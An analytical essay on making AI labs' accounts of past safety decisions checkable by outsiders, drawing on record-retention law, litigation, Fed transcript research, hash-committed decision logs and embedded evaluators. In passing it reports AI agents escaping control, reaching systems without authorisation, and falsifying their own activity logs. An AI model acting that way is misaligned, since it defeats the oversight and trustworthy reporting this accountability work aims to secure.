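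In the complaint, Bonta challenges OpenAI's account of its own conduct. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Monitoring logs could show whether an alert went off earlier and whether anyone opened it, and so whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. These are one side's allegations, but the lawsuit now requires OpenAI to preserve the relevant logs and messages.

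*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving governments ways to check their claims. Checking claims about past decisions depends on records that the Act mostly leaves to the companies.

### Stockbrokers' records

US stockbrokers have worked under much stricter rules for decades. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. They must keep copies of all communications relating to their business, including internal memos, for at least three years. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years. The duty depends on a message's subject, so a firm can't discard a message because it is embarrassing.

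Since 1997 the SEC has let firms keep these records electronically if they use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase. Since 2023 it has also allowed an ordinary system with an audit trail, which records each change or deletion with its time and author and lets the firm recreate the original. With such a system, OpenAI could show whether anyone had changed Holden Karnofsky's vote in its board minutes.

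Many brokers avoided the rule by using their own phones. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage business admitted that staff had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email for years without keeping the messages. Managing directors responsible for enforcing the rule had done the same. The firm paid $125 million to the SEC and its affiliates paid $75 million to a second regulator. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 more Wall Street firms a total of $1.1 billion, and by 2024 its penalties for such failures had passed $2 billion.

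These cases show that records can have large gaps for years despite a strict retention rule. They don't show that bankers were mostly hiding wrongdoing, and many were probably using the app their clients preferred. The cases also show that a regulator can enforce such a rule without proving what the missing messages contained. A lab that had promised to keep records of its release discussions would violate a similar rule just by holding them in a disappearing chat.

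The rule generally doesn't require firms to record telephone calls, so people who want to avoid leaving a record can still talk by phone. This limit would also matter at a lab.

### Statements in a share prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public faces stricter liability for what it tells investors. It must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing its business and risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement contained a material false statement when it took effect, or left out a material fact needed to keep it from misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or, usually, that they read the document. The company can't defend itself by showing that it investigated carefully, though directors, underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and officers who signed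 the statement can.

Suppose an investor buys a share at the offering price of $100 and sells it for $70 before suing. The claim is worth up to $30, minus any part of the loss that the company can prove had another cause. Across millions of shares, such claims could far exceed SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so this kind of liability now applies to its registration statement. If the statement said that the company had held a model back for four months, that would be an event claim that buyers could test in court. The stated reason for the delay would be harder to challenge. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that directors can be liable for misstating their reasons, but not merely because they privately had another motive. The statement must also mislead people about its subject. That case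 concerned a merger vote, but the court drew on it in *Omnicare* (2015), which applied section 11 to opinions and held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion.

Under that reasoning, investors would have a weak case against a lab that truly delayed a model for safety but didn't mention that it was also short of computing power, unless the omission misled them about something important to the shares' value. A claim about a lesson learned, such as that gradual release makes AI safer, would usually count as an opinion. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", because reasonable investors don't rely on them.

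Underwriters' lawyers commonly ask a company for documents to support the facts in its prospectus, so a lab's claims about its past may be checked more carefully before a share sale than before a blog post. Outsiders don't normally see the results, though, and a lab can avoid the legal risk by saying less about its past. Investors must sue over a prospectus within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have, and within three years of the offering, so this liability is of little help to historians.

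### British American Tobacco and the McCabe case

A company may also design a retention policy mainly to get rid of records. Rolah McCabe, who had lung cancer, sued British American Tobacco's Australian subsidiary in 2001. The subsidiary had destroyed thousands of documents under its "document retention policy", many of them in 1998, soon after earlier lawsuits by smokers ended. It had collected and scanned many of the documents for one of those lawsuits, and it destroyed the scans too.

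In March 2002, Justice Geoffrey Eames of the Supreme Court of Victoria found that the company had used the policy to destroy material that could harm it in future lawsuits, and that McCabe could no longer have a fair trial. He struck out the company's defence, and a jury awarded her A$700,000. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision that December, two months after McCabe died. It held that a court could punish a company for destroying documents before a lawsuit began only if the destruction amounted to contempt of court or an attempt to pervert the course of justice. It also rejected some of Eames's findings about the company's intentions and ordered a new trial. McCabe's family settled with the company in 2011.

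The two courts disagreed about both the law and the facts, so it would be wrong to cite the first ruling as if it still stood. Victoria responded with a 2006 act that made it a crime to destroy a document that is reasonably likely to be needed in a future legal case, if the person destroying it intends to keep it out of that case.

US law is also fairly permissive about ordinary deletion. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), a case about the shredding of documents on the energy company Enron, the Supreme Court observed that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. It saw nothing wrong with telling staff to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances. Since 2002, however, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation has been punishable by up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't started.

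An outsider can't infer much from a 90-day deletion schedule for messages alone. Deletion is more suspicious if the lab keeps safety discussions for less time than sales contracts, or if it deletes a file soon after a duty to keep it ends. The policy's drafting history is also useful, because somebody probably explained at the time what the policy was for.

### The tobacco archive

Despite these losses, cigarette companies' records became one of the largest corporate archives in the world. Minnesota sued the companies in 1994 and obtained about 35 million pages. Settlements in 1998 required the companies to open their document stores to the public and put many of the papers online. The University of California, San Francisco now hosts more than 14 million documents from the industry.

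A leak had already revealed some of these papers. In a 1963 memo, Addison Yeaman, a lawyer at British American Tobacco's US subsidiary Brown & Williamson, wrote: "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." In April 1994 the subsidiary's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, told Congress under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive. The memo shows that a senior company lawyer had once taken the opposite view for granted, but it doesn't prove that Sandefur lied, since another man had written it 31 years earlier.

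The tobacco industry's archive is so large that researchers could look for patterns instead of relying on a few striking memos. In 2006 the US judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades and had destroyed documents as part of this effort. The archive contains only documents that the companies had kept and their lawyers couldn't withhold as privileged. The industry is also an extreme case, so we can't infer much from it about how often other companies' accounts of their past are false.

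### Google's deleted chats

In the US, a company must preserve records for a lawsuit or investigation once it can reasonably expect one, a duty known as a legal hold. If a party loses electronic messages through carelessness, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the messages, the judge can also tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable, or decide the case against that party.

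Google tested the limits of this duty for years. In 2008 its managers told staff to think carefully before writing about sensitive subjects and made internal chats "off the record" by default. Later, Google deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. Under a legal hold, Google left employees to decide which chats were relevant and to save them.

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google in 2020 over its app store. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve relevant chats and had intended to keep them out of the case. He cited a chat in which chief executive Sundar Pichai asked to turn off the history for a group and then tried to delete that request. Donato told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic that December. By then Google had changed its system so that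 employees under a legal hold could no longer turn off their chat history.

Other judges criticised the same practices but didn't sanction Google for them. Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, wrote that the company had trained its employees "rather effectively" not to create "bad" evidence. He imposed no sanction because it wouldn't have changed the result. In an April 2025 ruling on online advertising, Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's conduct might well deserve a sanction, but she had enough other evidence to rule against the company without one.

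The competition cases involving Google show that a company can write less down because it fears lawsuits, and that this habit can last for more than a decade. Google also owns Google DeepMind, though nobody has shown that the deleted chats included discussions of AI safety. If similar advice reached the people who assess AI models, the lack of a written objection before a release would be weak evidence that nobody objected.

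A presumption against the company can help an opponent win a case, but it can't recover what the chats contained, so historians would still have to ask the participants what they remembered.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Companies often defend deletion by arguing that people stop writing candidly if they know their words will be kept. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US central bank. Staff had long taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and had kept typed transcripts. Most members didn't know about the transcripts until October 1993, when chairman Alan Greenspan was facing questions from Congress. The committee soon agreed to publish them after about five years.

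This gave researchers an unusually good natural experiment, a real-world change they can analyse much like an experiment. They normally can't compare recorded meetings with unrecorded ones, because the unrecorded ones leave nothing to study. At the Fed, they could read exactly what members had said before and after members learned about the transcripts.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, coded whether each member agreed or disagreed aloud with Greenspan's interest rate proposal. They counted spoken objections because formal votes against the chairman were rare, and a member can argue against a proposal and still vote for it. Members became less willing to voice disagreement after 1993.

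However, a simple comparison of the two periods could mislead. In February 1994 the Fed began announcing its decisions immediately, and economic conditions also changed. Either change might have affected how much people disagreed.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) dealt with this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by comparing newer members with experienced ones. Newer members still had reputations to build, so publication should have affected them more, while changes in the economy should have affected both groups about equally. The comparison is called difference-in-differences:

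estimated effect = (change among newer members) − (change among experienced members)

For example, if newer members' references to data rose by five per meeting and experienced members' rose by two, the estimate would be three. This would exclude any effect that publication had equally on both groups.

The researchers used a computer program to sort the members' words into topics, and found both good and bad effects. When newer members discussed the economy, they covered more topics and referred more to data, which suggests that they prepared better. When the committee debated interest rates, newer members took less part in back-and-forth argument and stayed closer to Greenspan's themes. The researchers call the first effect "discipline" and the second "conformity".

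To estimate whether newer members' better preparation or their greater caution mattered more, they measured how much the topics one member raised came up later in what others said. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the preparation mattered more. But influential members aren't necessarily right, and the researchers didn't show that the Fed set interest rates better.

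The objection about candour is therefore partly correct, but it doesn't show that keeping records does more harm than good. The 1993 change also differed from an ordinary retention rule. The Fed already had the transcripts, but its members now knew about them and expected them to be published under their names. Keeping a lab's messages for a regulator might affect its staff less than the 1993 change affected Fed members. But it could affect them more, because a frank message about a dangerous model could cause the company to lose a lawsuit, while Fed members mostly had to worry about their reputations.

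A retention rule leaves investigators with fewer frank messages only if it deters more of them than would otherwise have been lost. Suppose staff would write 100 frank messages about a release if the messages disappeared, and 10 would survive as screenshots or forwarded copies. If a retention rule reduced the number written to 60 but preserved them all, investigators would have 60 frank messages instead of 10. They would be worse off only if the rule deterred more than 90. The release decision could still suffer if one of the 40 unwritten messages would have contained a warning that nobody gave in any other way.

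Some of the missing disagreement may also have moved to private phone calls. Fed members could still telephone Greenspan before a meeting, and neither study could observe those calls. If so, the committee would have lost less disagreement than the transcripts suggest, but historians would have no transcript of the objections members made privately.

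## Designing records of safety decisions that outsiders can check

A retention rule preserves only what people happened to write down. A lab could make its later accounts much easier to check by writing a short record of each important safety decision before acting on it and giving outsiders a way to tell whether anyone has changed the record since. Several groups proposed parts of such a system in 2026, mostly to improve oversight rather than to help anyone judge a lab's history.

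### What the record should contain

A useful record needs at least eight entries. In this invented example, a lab is deciding on 3 March whether to release a model.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Should we release the model to all customers on 10 March? |
| Options | Release to everyone; release to 500 customers; wait four weeks for more tests |
| Evidence available that day | Six test reports, with version numbers; the biology test is unfinished |
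| Who could object | The heads of testing, security and product, any of whom could ask the directors for a review |
| Dissents | The head of testing wanted to wait for the biology result |
| Decision | Release to 500 customers, with the name of the person who decided |
| Reasons | Early biology scores were low; a rival may launch on 12 March |
| What would change it | A biology score above 40%, or two confirmed cases of misuse |

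Recording the evidence available at the time of a decision prevents anyone from later claiming, for example, that a biology test had already found no problems when its results were still pending. Listing who could object helps readers interpret a lack of objections, which means little if the head of testing wasn't in the room. The form should also leave space for commercial reasons, because if staff can enter only safety reasons, every decision will look like a safety decision.

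The last entry predicts what would prove the decision wrong, which helps outsiders check lesson claims because they can compare the prediction with what happened. If the biology score came back at 45% and the lab carried on without opening a new record, outsiders would know that the lab had ignored its own condition.

### What the 2026 proposals ask for

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this list. They want labs to record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary. The records would also cover earlier choices, such as which incidents the lab classed as minor, because these can settle a release long before the final meeting. Reviewers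 would judge the decision by what people knew at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that managers might otherwise avoid hard decisions to protect their records, as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep his death rate down.

Their list omits rejected options and what would change the decision, although they separately want each lab to publish what it must finish before its next major step.

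In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that records of safety decisions include a statement of what the decision-maker understood, what they did not grasp and whether those gaps mattered. They worry that AI tools can now write a coherent safety document that nobody at the company really understands. They would also record how the decision-maker framed the question, since "Is this model safe?" and "Is it safer than our rival's?" can have different answers. The statement covers four subjects, but colleagues' dissent is not among them. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company and have not yet tested whether such statements reflect what real decision-makers know.

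Miles Brundage, who disputed OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-2 release, has since led a large proposal for outside audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It calls for auditors to see governance records and figures on computing power, and to interview staff. It describes four levels of assurance, the top two of which aren't yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The proposal's eight principles cover what auditors should examine and how they should work, but not which decisions a lab must record.

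*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs report how long the models they use for their own research run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If labs reported these figures regularly, outsiders could use them to check a later claim that people had stayed in control. But the disclosures cover current practice, so a lab could make all of them without explaining why it approved a particular use.

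### Hash commitments

A lab may be willing to write a frank record but not to publish it. With a hash commitment, it can keep the record secret now and prove later that it hasn't altered it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The lab finishes the record and picks a long random number, *r*.
2. It computes *c* = H(record, *r*). H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 256 bits (zeros and ones). Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from *c* to the record.
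3. It publishes *c*, with the date, somewhere it can't edit afterwards.
4. Later, it reveals the record and *r*. Anyone can repeat the computation, and if the result is *c*, this is the file the lab had on that date.

The random number *r* prevents outsiders from discovering a record's contents by guessing. Suppose an outsider knows the form and can think of 1,000 plausible ways to fill it in. Without *r*, they could compute all 1,000 fingerprints and see which one matched.

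The lab must also be unable to prepare two different records with the same fingerprint. For SHA-256, the best general method would take about 2^128 attempts, which is far beyond any computer. But hash functions can become less secure as people find better attacks. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint under an older function, SHA-1. A lab could reduce this risk by publishing fingerprints from two unrelated functions.

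A fingerprint's date is only as trustworthy as the place that publishes it. To solve this problem, a company called Surety began printing a weekly fingerprint in the classified advertisements of the New York Times in 1995. A lab could send its fingerprints to several newspapers or archives.

### Chained logs

Separate commitments don't reveal whether a lab has quietly dropped one of its records. A chained log does, because each entry depends on the one before it:

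*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *c*ₙ)

Here *c*ₙ is the commitment to record number *n*, and *h*ₙ is the log's value after adding that commitment. Suppose a lab publishes *h*₁₀ in March and deletes record 6 in June. Anyone who recomputes the log from the nine remaining commitments will get a final value that doesn't match the one from March. Inserting an invented warning between records 6 and 7 would also change every later value.

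Because the log contains commitments and not the records, the lab can show an auditor record 6 without revealing the others. It can also destroy the text of record 6, perhaps for privacy, but the commitment *c*₆ remains as evidence that the record existed.

Only entries made before the last published value are protected, so a lab that publishes once a month has up to a month to change its newest entries. It must also publish in one public place, or it could show different logs to different people.

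### What a matching hash doesn't prove

A record can be false or incomplete even if its hash matches. Staff can write a false reason in the original record, and the hash will still match. They can also settle the difficult part by phone and leave it out of the record, or keep a second, franker record elsewhere.

A lab could also write two records of the same decision, one giving safety as the reason and the other giving cost, commit to both, and later reveal whichever suits it. To make this harder, the lab could publish a plain label with each commitment, such as "Decision 14, start of training", and allow only one entry per decision. Any correction would be a new entry that refers to the old one.

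Auditors can catch some false entries by choosing for themselves which records to open. Suppose a log has 200 entries, ten of which conflict with the lab's emails. An auditor who opens 20 at random and compares them with the emails has a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten, and opening 40 raises the chance to 90%. Sampling the log won't reveal decisions that nobody logged. To find those, the auditor should start from events that outsiders know about, such as model releases, and check that each has an entry.

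Rosenbacke and colleagues report that AI agents falsified their own activity logs in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, and they therefore call for a separate system to record what an agent does.

### Auditors and regulators

In October, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions they publish. But Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

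An earlier METR review shows why outside scrutiny is useful. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences, and labs could do the same when they revise their own accounts.

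Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and notes that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers should still prefer findings that a second group has confirmed.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

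Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This condition would seriously hinder historical work, though Apollo may tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on the pilot may leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions.

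These projects examine models and safeguards more than past decisions, but their methods could be used for both. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims and report the results publicly. Those claims could include the developer's explanation of why it delayed a model last year.

Regulators have stronger legal powers, but they usually keep what they see confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor inside each lab, paid from a common fund and able to stop certain actions. They model this on bank supervision, and admit that strong powers can go unused. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest power.

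### Outside custody and inside historians

A hash can't restore a file the lab has lost. To prevent such losses, a lab could deposit encrypted copies with a university archive, for release on a fixed date. It could split the key among five institutions so that any three could open the file together, even if the lab objected. A court might order the institutions to open it early, as happened with the Boston College tapes.

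Historians working inside an organisation can investigate more deeply than a visiting auditor. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear weapons and nuclear power, hired the historian Richard Hewlett. He and his co-authors had security clearances and worked from secret files, and officials checked their manuscripts for classified information. Their first two volumes, *The New World* (1962) and *Atomic Shield* (1969), cover the years to 1952. Readers couldn't see many of the files cited in the footnotes, so at first they had to trust the historians. Researchers could check the references later, as the files were opened.

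The commission's historians could follow one decision through thousands of papers. But they worked for the agency they were writing about, and each volume appeared at least 16 years after the events in it. A lab that wanted a credible history would have to let an outside body choose and pay the historian, and the history would have to appear much sooner.

Such a record would also need a narrow definition of what its reviewers may cut. To protect its reputation rather than national security, the Atomic Energy Commission told officials in a 1947 memo to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

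### Secrets, lawyers and cost

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are reasonable, though commercial details usually lose their value within a few years. A lab could put sensitive details, such as a description of a security hole, in an attachment with its own commitment. It could then later disclose the reasons for a decision without revealing the hole. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar compromises, such as publishing proportions instead of raw figures and sharing some facts with auditors before publishing them.

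Privacy matters most for people who object. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the name of the person who made the decision but show the names of anyone who challenged it only to the supervisor. In a team of three, coworkers will guess who objected, so dissenters also need protection from retaliation.

Legal privilege is harder to deal with. In the United States, confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice are generally protected from disclosure, and a company can lose that protection by showing them to an auditor. A lab that routed every safety discussion through its lawyers could therefore withhold much of the evidence, or at least make opponents fight over each document. Labs would do better to keep legal advice in a separate file and note in the decision record only when lawyers advised and on what subject. Plaintiffs could still obtain the rest of the record, which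 may make staff less candid.

The paperwork itself would cost little. If a lab recorded 150 decisions a year and spent eight hours of staff time on each record, the total would be 1,200 hours, or about two-thirds of one full-time job. A company like Anthropic could easily afford that. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion in its share sale. Small developers could limit the records to their largest models.

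### Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph. According to Amodei, the delay was at least six weeks, "from November to January", and was "primarily" to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. He added that it was "not due to any safety or security incidents" or a credible concern that one had occurred.

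Anthropic had already said that a coordinated slowdown would require a credible way to show that labs had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. After an earlier, temporary slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

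| Claim | Records that would test it | Who could see them | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining moved from November to January | Training plans from before the decision; chip reservations; logs of the first large job | METR's team; chip suppliers, in part | Whether the November date was firm |
| The main purpose was security and alignment | The decision record; a list of work to finish before starting; staff transfers; logs of what the chips did instead | METR's team; Anthropic's directors | How much other reasons counted |
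| No incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it | Incident register; open security alerts; decision-makers' messages; separate interviews | METR's team, in part; regulators with legal powers | Worries that nobody wrote down |

The delay is the easiest claim to confirm. METR could publish the planned and actual starting dates without revealing any technical details. It would have to define the start carefully, because a lab could run large preliminary jobs in December and call them something else. Exact dates matter because "November to January" could mean any gap from 32 to 91 days. In a September passage quoted by Gyges, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of commitments on pace, so confirming the delay would fit their role.

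The evidence about why Anthropic delayed pretraining is more mixed. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects. If personnel records confirm this, they would support Amodei's explanation, because moving so many people is expensive. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested instead that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to the later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's plans from the summer would show whether it had already scheduled a gap in pretraining.

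Publicity is another possible reason. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, amid criticism from AI safety advocates, and that the shares rose on the news. A memo written before the decision that predicted a rise in the share price would be relevant, because the rise alone doesn't show that Anthropic expected it.

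Anthropic could still produce good evidence about its reasons, because the delay was still under way in early December. It could list the security and alignment work that it must finish before training starts, publish a hash of the list so that later changes could be detected, and let METR check the results in January. If training began on schedule with half the list unfinished, the safety explanation would look much weaker.

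Amodei's claim that no incident caused the delay would remain the hardest to verify. He did not write that there had been no incidents, and Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic had already found four cases in 2026 in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Neither an incident register listing those four cases nor an empty one would show whether an incident caused the delay.

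"Credible concern" is also a matter of judgement. An engineer who reported strange network traffic in October and a manager who dismissed the report might honestly disagree about whether the concern was credible. Staff might also not recognise an incident until later. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. METR could compare every alert open in November with the papers for the decision, then separately interview the people who made it, but it would still miss a worry that one of them had never mentioned to anyone.
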